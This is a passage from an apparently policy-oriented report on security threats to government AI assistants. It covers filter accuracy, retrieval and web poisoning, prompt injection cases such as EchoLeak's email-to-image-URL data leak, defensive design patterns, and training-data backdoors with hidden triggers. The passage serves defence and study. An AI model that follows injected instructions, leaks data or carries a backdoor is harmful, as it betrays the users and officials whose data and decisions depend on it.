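With the stricter setting, staff would have to check nearly 4,000 alarms to find 370 attacks, and would still miss 138. Most of the alarms are false because harmless questions outnumber attacks by about 51 to 1. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.4%, and lower still on a service where attacks are rarer.

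GDS doesn't use CivicShield, but the example shows that a filter can look effective and still be a nuisance in practice. An owner should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate as well as the share of attacks caught.

All of the wrongly blocked items behind the overall 2.9% came from the 150 harmless multi-turn conversations about government services. The software blocked 14% of those conversations and none of the other 570 items, which were mostly single prompts from public test sets. Patil had put security-related messages into 40% of the conversations to make them difficult, so the software might block real users less often. But these conversations are the closest thing in the test to what a government assistant receives, so 14% is probably a better guide than 2.9% to the risk of wrongly blocking real users.

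The results for attacks also depend heavily on who wrote the test. The software detected 70% of the jailbreak attempts that Patil wrote in the style of JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, but only 47% of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench itself. In the cautious mode, it blocked just 2% of them. It detected all ten requests about malware, its best result, because its sample sentences were mostly about hacking. It detected only 20% of requests for harassment or discrimination and 40% of those for disinformation, the outputs most likely to embarrass a government.

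CivicShield did detect every example of two types of gradual multi-turn attack, usually around the middle of the conversation. This is encouraging, but Patil wrote all 70 of those attacks, and nobody adjusted them to get past the software. The simulation also measured only detection, not whether an assistant would have given a bad answer. When Patil sent 30 undetected requests to a very small language model, it complied with 26. Leading models would refuse many more, so a modern assistant could do much better.

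### Poisoning the document store

Poisoning, in this context, means adding false or hostile text to the material a system retrieves. (Poisoning the training data to plant a backdoor is a different attack, on the model itself.)

A large collection of genuine documents provides little protection against a few malicious ones. In one attack that Patil cites, researchers added five malicious documents to a collection of a million and succeeded up to 90% of the time. In another, ten planted passages made up 0.04% of the collection, and the system retrieved hostile text 98.2% of the time.

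This is possible because the search returns only the passages closest to the question. An attacker can therefore write a passage that closely matches likely questions about, for example, maternity pay. The other 999,995 documents don't matter if the planted ones rank above them. The attacker has to guess the questions, which is easy for common benefits and harder for unusual personal circumstances.

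Getting a document into the collection is often the hardest part. For GOV.UK Chat, an attacker would need to be able to publish on GOV.UK. This step is much easier if a department lets its staff assistant search consultation responses, complaints or evidence from applicants, because outsiders are supposed to send it those documents. The department could keep outside material in a separate collection and tell the model and the user where each passage came from. Staff might then notice that an apparent statement of policy came from a member of the public.

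### Flooding the web

An assistant that searches the open web has no such barrier. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, calls manipulating what chatbots find online "RAG poisoning". A growing industry already works to get clients' material into chatbots' answers. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes a test in which chatbots began recommending a fictitious fitness tracker within hours. Sellers on Chinese shopping sites charge about $520 to $4,765 for three months' use of tools for influencing chatbots' answers, which any government could afford.

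The best-known political example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper by developers who remove the network's sites from their training data, reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. The sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. They mostly copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

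Few people seem to read the articles. The Decoder noted that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, therefore suspected that the articles were meant for machines, a tactic they named "LLM grooming". Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes this only as a potential intent. A more mundane explanation is that copying articles automatically costs almost nothing and large numbers look good to whoever pays for them.

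### How much propaganda reaches the answers

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false stories in 33% of their answers, in a test that used 15 stories. The figure became widely known, but later studies suggest that it probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary use.

The peer-reviewed *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes an April 2025 test in which researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Russian disinformation. They repeated each question from Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a site in the Pravda network. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Most of the others that cited the network warned that the claims were unverified or disputed, though about a third presented them as one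 side of conflicting reports.

The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation. They proposed that chatbots usually cite Pravda because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for an invented event, for example, may find only the site that made it up. Nearly all the citations in the researchers' test came in response to narrow questions that closely matched a Pravda story.

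Two other tests found few traces of the Pravda network. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined 300 chatbot answers in five languages and found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of them, but only two links to Pravda sites. State-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited Pravda in only two of 30 queries, although the network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years.

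Newer tests of Russian and other state propaganda give widely different results, largely because they use different questions. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions based on recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They failed less often than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both chatbots and search engines.

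*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reports much worse results. GDI chose subjects that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream outlets had hardly covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral answered yes in one run, but when GDI asked the question eight times, it gave four different kinds of answer. Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's claim and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

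Both of those answers count towards the 70%, even though Claude's would be quite useful to a careful reader. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers on contested claims. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. These are still poor results, but the questions were chosen because good information was missing.

Propaganda from a single organisation can also be more effective than the Pravda network's mass of copied articles. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% served the operation's purpose by endorsing its claims or treating them as a legitimate part of the debate. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned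 outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that about 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model that OpenAI had since retired and had never offered in the public version of ChatGPT.

Miller, who led the Demos research, points out that the group's material appeared through 437 different links, so a single source could look like many. False claims can also gain credibility by appearing alongside reputable sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia's source links include Pravda sites. Filtering out the original site will not necessarily remove a claim that has spread elsewhere.

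GDI tried such a filter on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Without the filter, 30 of 34 answers involved search results from those sites, and with it only one did. But a similar number of answers agreed with the false claim in both conditions, 10 in one and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but the result suggests that counting Pravda links is a poor way to measure how much propaganda changes answers.

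None of these audits shows that flooding the web caused a particular share of the false answers. To show that, researchers would need to compare the same chatbot with and without the planted material, as GDI began to do. The evidence so far is consistent with a limited effect on ordinary questions and a potentially large one on obscure subjects.

For governments, the difference matters more for staff than for the public. GOV.UK Chat searches only GOV.UK, so its search won't return a false article about a Ukrainian village, and few members of the public would ask it about the village. But an official preparing a briefing on the war might ask a staff assistant with web access about the village on a day when only Russian sources have written about it. The assistant should show where its claims came from and how many independent sources support them, and the official should check them before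 putting them in the briefing.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary error

Chatbots also give false answers when no attacker is involved. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested general-purpose models on more than 22,000 questions about public services and compared their answers with official information from GOV.UK. The models were generally accurate, but their worst answers could have made someone lose time or money. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that a parent would need a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. In reply to a pregnant woman, Qwen3-32B wrongly described a maternity grant as available in Scotland.

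Asking for shorter answers made the models less accurate. Patil notes that they also attempted nearly every question, even when they were likely to be wrong. The Open Data Institute tested the models themselves, rather than GOV.UK Chat, so the results don't show how often that service makes mistakes. They do show the kind of ordinary errors among which an attacker's false answer could go unnoticed. A user who is given a wrong rule about a grant has no way to tell whether it came from a planted document or from the model.

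The owner can often find out why an assistant stated a false rule by looking at the passages it retrieved. If one of them contains the rule, staff should find out who published it and check for a stolen login. If all the passages were correct, the model or its instructions probably caused the mistake. The owner can check this only if the system keeps a record of the retrieved passages as well as the final answers.

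The best-known embarrassing chatbot answers look like ordinary errors rather than the results of attacks. New York City's MyCity chatbot advised businesses to break laws on housing discrimination, employment and payments, and the city eventually shut it down. Patil attributes this to security weaknesses but describes no attacker. GOV.UK Chat made a mistake about the income limit for tax-free childcare when a tax expert asked it a straightforward question. A tribunal awarded an Air Canada customer 812 Canadian dollars because the airline's chatbot gave wrong advice about bereavement fares. Public bodies may face similar claims if people lose money by following an official assistant's advice.

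None of these is a confirmed state-linked attack on a public government assistant. The Russian operations described above are related but much less direct, because they targeted the sources that commercial chatbots read.

A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that states haven't tried. An attack meant to embarrass has to become public to work, so if official assistants rarely appear in scandals about offensive answers, successful attacks of that kind are probably rare. It would still be hard to tell whether a state or a prankster was behind a particular screenshot. Poisoned guidance works best when nobody notices it, and a page owner who did notice might correct it quietly, so the public record could miss most of these attacks, including successful ones.

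## Hidden instructions in the documents an assistant reads

A poisoned document can mislead the person who reads an assistant's answer. It can also contain instructions for the model, and then the damage depends on what the assistant can do. GOV.UK Chat can only write text, so the worst result is a bad answer. A staff assistant that can open case files and send email might send the files to whoever wrote the document.

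### The confused deputy

Programmers knew about a similar problem long before language models existed. A confused deputy is a program that a user tricks into misusing authority the user doesn't have. The textbook example is a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer. The compiler records each job in a billing file that ordinary users don't have permission to change. Users can also tell the compiler where to save its error messages. If someone gives the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrites everyone's billing records.

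The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to the file, so the user didn't have to steal a password or break into anything. Programmers can fix this by making the compiler use its own permission only for billing and the user's permission for any file the user names. The fix is reliable because the software can always track which file names came from the user.

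### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025, David C of the NCSC used the confused deputy problem to explain why prompt injection is hard to prevent. He began with SQL injection because he had noticed that many experienced security staff assumed the two were alike.

A programmer can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the user's text separately to fill the blank. The database never treats that text as part of the command, however cleverly an attacker words it. If someone types an instruction to delete all records into the "surname" box, the database handles it as a surname.

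A language model's prompt has no such blank, because instructions and outside text arrive as a single sequence of tokens. David C thinks that training a model to tell them apart adds a distinction that the technology doesn't enforce. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", for which there may never be a complete fix like the one that works for the compiler.

He therefore wants designers to limit the model's actions with ordinary software, which an attacker can't manipulate with written instructions. If the remaining risk is still too high, owners may need to do the job without a language model. He also tells buyers to be wary of any product marketed as stopping prompt injection.

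SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. Safer methods became standard only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. David C fears a similar wave of attacks if developers put language models into most applications with as little care.

### Can a safe system contain an unsafe model?

David C's argument that next-token prediction leads to lasting confusion between instructions and data is open to question. A model that predicts one token at a time can still learn to translate or to refuse dangerous requests, so it might also learn to ignore commands in text marked as data. David C himself says only that a full fix may never come.

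However, the evidence so far supports him. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a model trained for this purpose, they succeeded 96% of the time. Even with a much better model, the owner would know only how often it resisted the attacks people had tried. By contrast, a programmer who uses a parameterised query knows from its design that the database won't run any input as a command, however it is worded.

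Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a system can be secure even if the model inside it isn't. They expect models to remain vulnerable, and point out that researchers still can't stop people fooling image-recognition models after more than a decade of work. They propose that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. If ordinary software enforces this rule, it holds however cleverly an attacker words the text.

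They offer this only for assistants built for particular tasks, and think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can provide reliable guarantees with current models. David C recommends their paper, so the two sides agree on most of the practical advice. The lack of reliable guarantees is a problem for buyers and sellers of general staff assistants, which are attractive because they can help with almost anything an official does. Gavish (2026), who works on the security of Google's own office assistant, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem you "solve" and then leave behind.

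### EchoLeak, from email to possible leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Outlook, Word and other office programs, and can search the emails and files that its user can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak data. They named the flaw EchoLeak and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, called it the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

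The attack began with an ordinary-looking business email. The researchers wrote its instructions as if for the human recipient and didn't mention Copilot, and Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let the message through. The recipient didn't have to open it. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the email could refer to a common subject, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence. When the employee later asked Copilot about that subject, Copilot's search found the email and added it to the prompt.

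Copilot then followed the email's instructions, picking out sensitive information and putting it into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software automatically tried to load the image, it sent that address, and the information in it, to the attacker's server. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links and a rule that allowed images only from approved sites. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the researchers got round both. The employee might have noticed what looked like a broken image, but the email had told Copilot not to mention where the instructions came from.

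Copilot was a confused deputy, because it used the employee's access to retrieve files for an outsider who couldn't open them. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three features that together leave a system open to this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to text from attackers and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them would have stopped EchoLeak.

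Adding more filters gives less protection than it seems to. The researchers worked on each obstacle until they found a gap, then combined the gaps. If they had sent attacks at random, three independent filters that each stopped 90% of attacks would have let through only one in 1,000.

Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025 and announced it on 11 June. It made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The official record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) describes the flaw as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

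There is no sign that anyone used EchoLeak to steal data. Microsoft said that attackers had not obtained any, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*. CISA, the American civilian cyber security agency, recorded "none" under exploitation three days after the announcement. But most of this evidence ultimately depends on Microsoft, and the attack left victims little to notice. Microsoft took about four months to fix the flaw after it was reported. A ministry using Copilot at the time could not have fixed the flaw itself, and would have relied largely on Microsoft to find out whether anyone had exploited it.

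### More Copilot flaws in 2026

Researchers have since found several similar flaws. The security company Varonis found one, SearchLeak, that needed one click on a genuine microsoft.com link, The Next Web reported. It could expose emails, files and two-step login codes, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026).

Varonis also found CoSnitch, which mainly affected the personal version of Copilot. A hostile web page could put instructions into Copilot's memory, where they could influence later conversations even after the user changed their password (IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Copilot svela l'input segreto che ha permesso di violarlo*).

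On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. The researchers used AI agents to write and test the hostile emails. One attack sent data out through an image, another through documents that Copilot created, and a third through the isolated area where Copilot runs code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

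| Flaw | Made public | What the victim had to do | Fixed | Known use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Ask Copilot a related question | May 2025 | None |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Click a link | By mid-June 2026 | None at disclosure |
| CoSnitch | August 2026 | Open a link | August 2026 | None found |
| ReLeak | December 2026 | Use Copilot normally | September to November 2026 | None known |

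The Cato researchers complained that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Their employer sells security products, so they have an interest in saying so, but the flaws fit David C's argument. Microsoft blocked particular routes for taking data out, while Copilot could still treat outside text as instructions. SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks used the same service, Bing, to fetch the image that carried the data out.

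### What attackers have done so far

All four Copilot cases are proofs of concept. They show that a skilled team could have stolen data, but not that a state or anyone else did. The evidence of real use involves different, cruder attacks.

In August 2026, the security company ESET reported that UAC-0099, a group it describes as Russia-aligned, had put text aimed at AI tools into a malicious script used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The text was a comment, which had no effect on how the script ran, and it asked for help in making a nuclear weapon. ESET believes the group hoped that an AI system scanning the file would refuse to continue before reaching the harmful code. The script was designed to install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses. The group usually targets transport and energy, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in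 malware to trip AI safety*.

Here the attacker wants the model to refuse, which is the opposite of a jailbreaker's aim. A model that is more cautious about dangerous subjects may therefore be easier to stop. ESET calls the technique an attempt and gives no example of a scanner that it defeated. Other malware had used the same trick by June. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, pointed out that conventional detection still works on such files, because it looks for known patterns of code and the subject of a comment doesn't affect it. The trick threatens only an organisation that has a language model check files first and treats a missing answer as a sign that the file is safe. ESET advises running further checks whenever the model refuses or doesn't answer.

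The UAC-0099 case is good evidence that a state-linked attacker expects to encounter language models and writes text for them. It wasn't an attack on a government AI assistant, and nobody stole data through a model, but an attacker could easily use the same trick against such an assistant. For example, a person under investigation might add a forbidden request to a long document in the hope that the staff's AI assistant would refuse to summarise it.

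Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes a monthly snapshot of two to three billion web pages. It published the results on 23 April 2026, according to Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*. The researchers searched for typical phrases, used Google's Gemini model to assess whether the text seemed out of place, and then checked the results by hand. They needed the extra checks because most of the first matches were articles about prompt injection.

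Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, instructions for better summaries, or efforts to keep AI systems away. One page lured AI systems to another page that never finished loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but these were simple and mostly looked like experiments. Google found little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

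The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't give the totals, so this could mean a rise from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The survey also left out most social media and could miss injections with unusual wording. More importantly, the results are weak evidence about targeted attacks, though they are reassuring about the ordinary web. A spy who wanted a ministry's files would probably email the ministry, and no survey of public web pages would find that email.

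### Defences and what they depend on

Marking outside text as data takes little effort and stops careless attacks, but the study of 12 defences found that attackers who adapt can usually get round it. Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks practically worthless for security, because an attacker will look for the 1% it misses and needs only one success. That is too harsh for a service that mainly faces pranksters, but about right for one that holds secrets a foreign state wants.

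A stronger approach limits a model's privileges to those of the least trusted source it has read. David C takes this rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. After reading a stranger's email, for example, the model should be unable to do anything the stranger couldn't do. This is close to the fix for the compiler, but a model mixes all the text it receives, so the limit has to apply to everything it does after reading the email.

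The rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot could not have searched internal files while an outsider's message was in the prompt. It would also have removed one of Copilot's main attractions, the ability to search an inbox and a file store together.

Designers can recover some of that usefulness by separating planning from reading. In CaMeL, a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, a model first writes a short program for the user's task, and ordinary software then runs it. If an official asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their manager, the program would read the calendar, pass the entries to a second model to format, and email the result to the manager's address. The second model has no tools.

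A hostile calendar entry could still spoil the schedule or add a false appointment, but it could not make the assistant open another file or add another step, because the program was complete before any model processed the entry. The method works less well when the next step depends on a document's contents. If an official asks the assistant to "do whatever this email asks", the assistant cannot write a useful plan in advance.

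Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call CaMeL's approach "code-then-execute", and describe it as one of six patterns.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A hostile request can trigger a listed action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
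| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Corrupt the text that passes between them |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that ordinary software runs | Corrupt the text that the program handles |
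| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Distort the query, but not give fresh instructions for the answer |

The patterns limit what an attacker can make the assistant do, but none of them makes the assistant's text trustworthy. Their designers recommend combining several.

Human approval is often less safe than it sounds. A tired official may approve anything, and a leak may be impossible to see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a draft email that contains sensitive data in characters that don't appear on the screen. They also warn against skipping approval for messages to coworkers, because an attacker might use one to ask the recipient to ignore a security alert.

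Logs don't prevent an injection, but they can expose an attacker who is still refining one. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so he suggests recording the model's inputs and outputs and watching for failed attempts to use tools.

### An assistant for benefits emails

Suppose a benefits office receives 400 emails a day from the public. Its AI assistant reads each one, looks up the claimant's record and sends a reply. An attacker asks an ordinary question about a payment date and, in the same email, hides an instruction to look up someone else and include that person's home address in the reply.

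In the simplest design, the assistant can query any record that an official can. It has access to private data, reads hostile text and can send information out, so the model's judgement is the only protection for the address. Marking the email as outside text would make the model less likely to follow the hidden instructions, but if it did follow them, the attacker would still get the address.

The biggest improvement is to stop the model from choosing which record to open. Claimants could log in to send messages, and the office's software could open only the sender's own record while the assistant handles that message. The database would then reject queries about anyone else. Attackers can forge email addresses, so the assistant should have no access to records when it handles ordinary emails, and should reply with general guidance or a request to log in.

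The office could go further and separate reading from acting. A model without tools would sort each message into one of a few categories, such as "payment date" or "change of address". Ordinary software would then look up the date and put it into a standard letter. An attacker could get a message put into the wrong category, but would gain little from receiving the wrong letter. However, an official would have to answer messages that don't fit any category, such as one in which a claimant writes about a bereavement, a new job and a missed payment.

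If the office wants the assistant to write original replies, a model has to see the message and the record together. The login rule still protects other claimants, but the attacker could get a reply that promises money or insults the minister, and publish it. The record may also contain hostile text, for example if staff pasted in an earlier email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore treat a database as untrusted if outsiders can influence its contents.

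Having an official check all 400 replies at 30 seconds each would take three hours and 20 minutes a day, and few people would stay alert for that long. It would be better to require approval only for actions that could do serious harm, such as changing the bank account that receives the payments. The log should link every query to the message that led to it. A refused query for another person's record would then be a reliable warning of an attack, because ordinary messages should almost never lead to such a query.

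### What the security agencies advise

Six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, including the NSA and the NCSC, wrote joint guidance on AI agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The guidance is a public part of the intelligence agencies' work on AI. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It adds that simpler automation may be safer for repetitive work.

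Under this advice, the benefits office shouldn't give an agent any access to claimants' records. The version with fixed categories and standard letters is easier to defend because ordinary software does the sensitive part.

The agencies illustrate the confused deputy with an agent that handles procurement. Its owner gives it access to finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires. They also recommend that its login credentials expire when the task is done, and that software check its permissions at every request instead of only at the start.

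In another of their examples, an insider asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both. They advise owners to keep agents from writing to the logs and to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent could be manipulated into not asking for it. Owners should start with small tasks, extend access gradually and make sure they can undo what an agent has done.

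Some of the other recommendations, such as filters for injected instructions and a second agent that checks the first one's tasks, depend on the kind of judgement that David C doesn't trust. The agencies reasonably present these as extra layers, but their long checklists list them alongside much firmer controls. A department that installed every filter on the list but left an agent with too much access could be little safer than before.

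The agencies admit that tests for agents are still immature. Small changes in wording can alter the results, and the tests cover only part of what happens in real use, so a good result is a weak reason to give an agent more power. This matters for GDS's plans, because an agent that changes the address on a driving licence or registers someone to vote is hard to describe as low-risk.

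## Risks that come with the model and its supplier

Strict permissions limit what hostile text can do to an assistant, but most governments also depend on a model and cloud service that someone else built. Hersey (2025) pointed out in *UK government's flawed chatbot sows doubt around AI sovereignty and trust* that GOV.UK Chat ran entirely on American technology hosted in Ireland when its app pilot began in October 2025.

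A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target buys or downloads. An attacker could poison a language model's training data, tamper with the model file or break into the supplier. A foreign state that can give the supplier orders may not need to attack.

### The 250-document experiment

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses text from the public web. An attacker can plant documents there in the hope of giving a future model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, attacking larger models would take an unrealistic number of documents, because they train on more text.

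In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, showed that this assumption was wrong for at least one simple backdoor (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model writes. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

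With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger but still wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The measure of gibberish was perplexity, roughly how unpredictable each token is. A rise of 50 means noticeably worse text, and the successful attacks raised it by more than 200.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. At the 0.1% share used in earlier research, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

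The planted backdoor made the model write gibberish, which would annoy a chatbot's users but leak nothing. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without training the model further. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

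The same team also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. An attacker would find it harder to tamper with these examples than with the public web, but could perhaps do it through a contractor who writes them.

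### From gibberish to harmful actions

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) described a much more dangerous backdoor. The researchers trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. A folder name containing a particular company's name triggered the backdoor, so an ordinary request from that company's staff could set it off. The agent would then issue a command to download and run whatever program the attacker had put online.

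The largest model issued this command for 92.7% of the test requests, and the smallest for 13.1%. These figures overstate the attacker's chance of success on a single attempt, because the researchers tried each request 32 times and counted it if the command appeared at least once. But an agent in daily use would also encounter the trigger many times.

This backdoor took far more poisoned text than the gibberish attack did, about 500,000 documents or 0.1% of the training text. When the researchers used 2,500 documents and a rarer kind of trigger, the command appeared for only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run, so 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor.

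A state could easily generate 500,000 documents with a language model, but getting them into a developer's training data is harder. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this would work using comments on web pages. Of the 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13% per page.

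At that rate, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data, which is feasible with automated posting. Getting 500,000 comments in would take almost 400 million pages. Even the 190,000 figure is probably too low, because the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens.

Studies differ on how much later clean training weakens a backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival in a model with 709 million parameters, and later training removed more than 85% of the effect. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on pairs of better and worse answers switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that the same kind of training made almost no difference. The experiments planted different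 behaviours at different stages, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a government can't assume that its supplier's later training will remove a backdoor.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests because those tests almost never contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

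Running more tests barely helps to find a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of three words from a list of 10,000. There are a trillion possible sequences, so a tester who tried a million would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. The rule of three, which gave an upper limit for GOV.UK Chat's jailbreak rate, doesn't help either, because it only works if future messages resemble the ones in the test, and an attacker who knows the trigger will send one that doesn't.

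The trigger can also be something testers might not think to vary, such as the date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that secretly sends data out when the date it receives is in 2026, while giving the user the same answer as before. A ministry that tested the agent in 2025 would have found nothing wrong, and in 2026 its staff would have noticed the leak only if they checked the log of the agent's actions.

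IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, announced a programme in 2019 to detect backdoors in finished models, because buyers rarely see how a supplier trained them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights is quick but works best on small models. Working backwards from the model to find the backdoor's trigger was more successful but needs much more computing power. The report calls large language models an unsolved "security crisis", because the possible inputs are so numerous and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase. The researchers also found no reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model.

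Scanners may now be able to detect some backdoored models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But with so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The largest model in the test had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

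A search for a backdoor can be useful even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" from a model whose real trigger was a specially marked form of the word "deployment". None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but they would have helped an investigator narrow the search.

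Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. The limits on the benefits office's assistant would also help here, because they apply whether an instruction comes from an email or from the model's training. But they wouldn't stop a backdoor from producing a false or offensive answer.

### Tampered files and the March 2026 guidance

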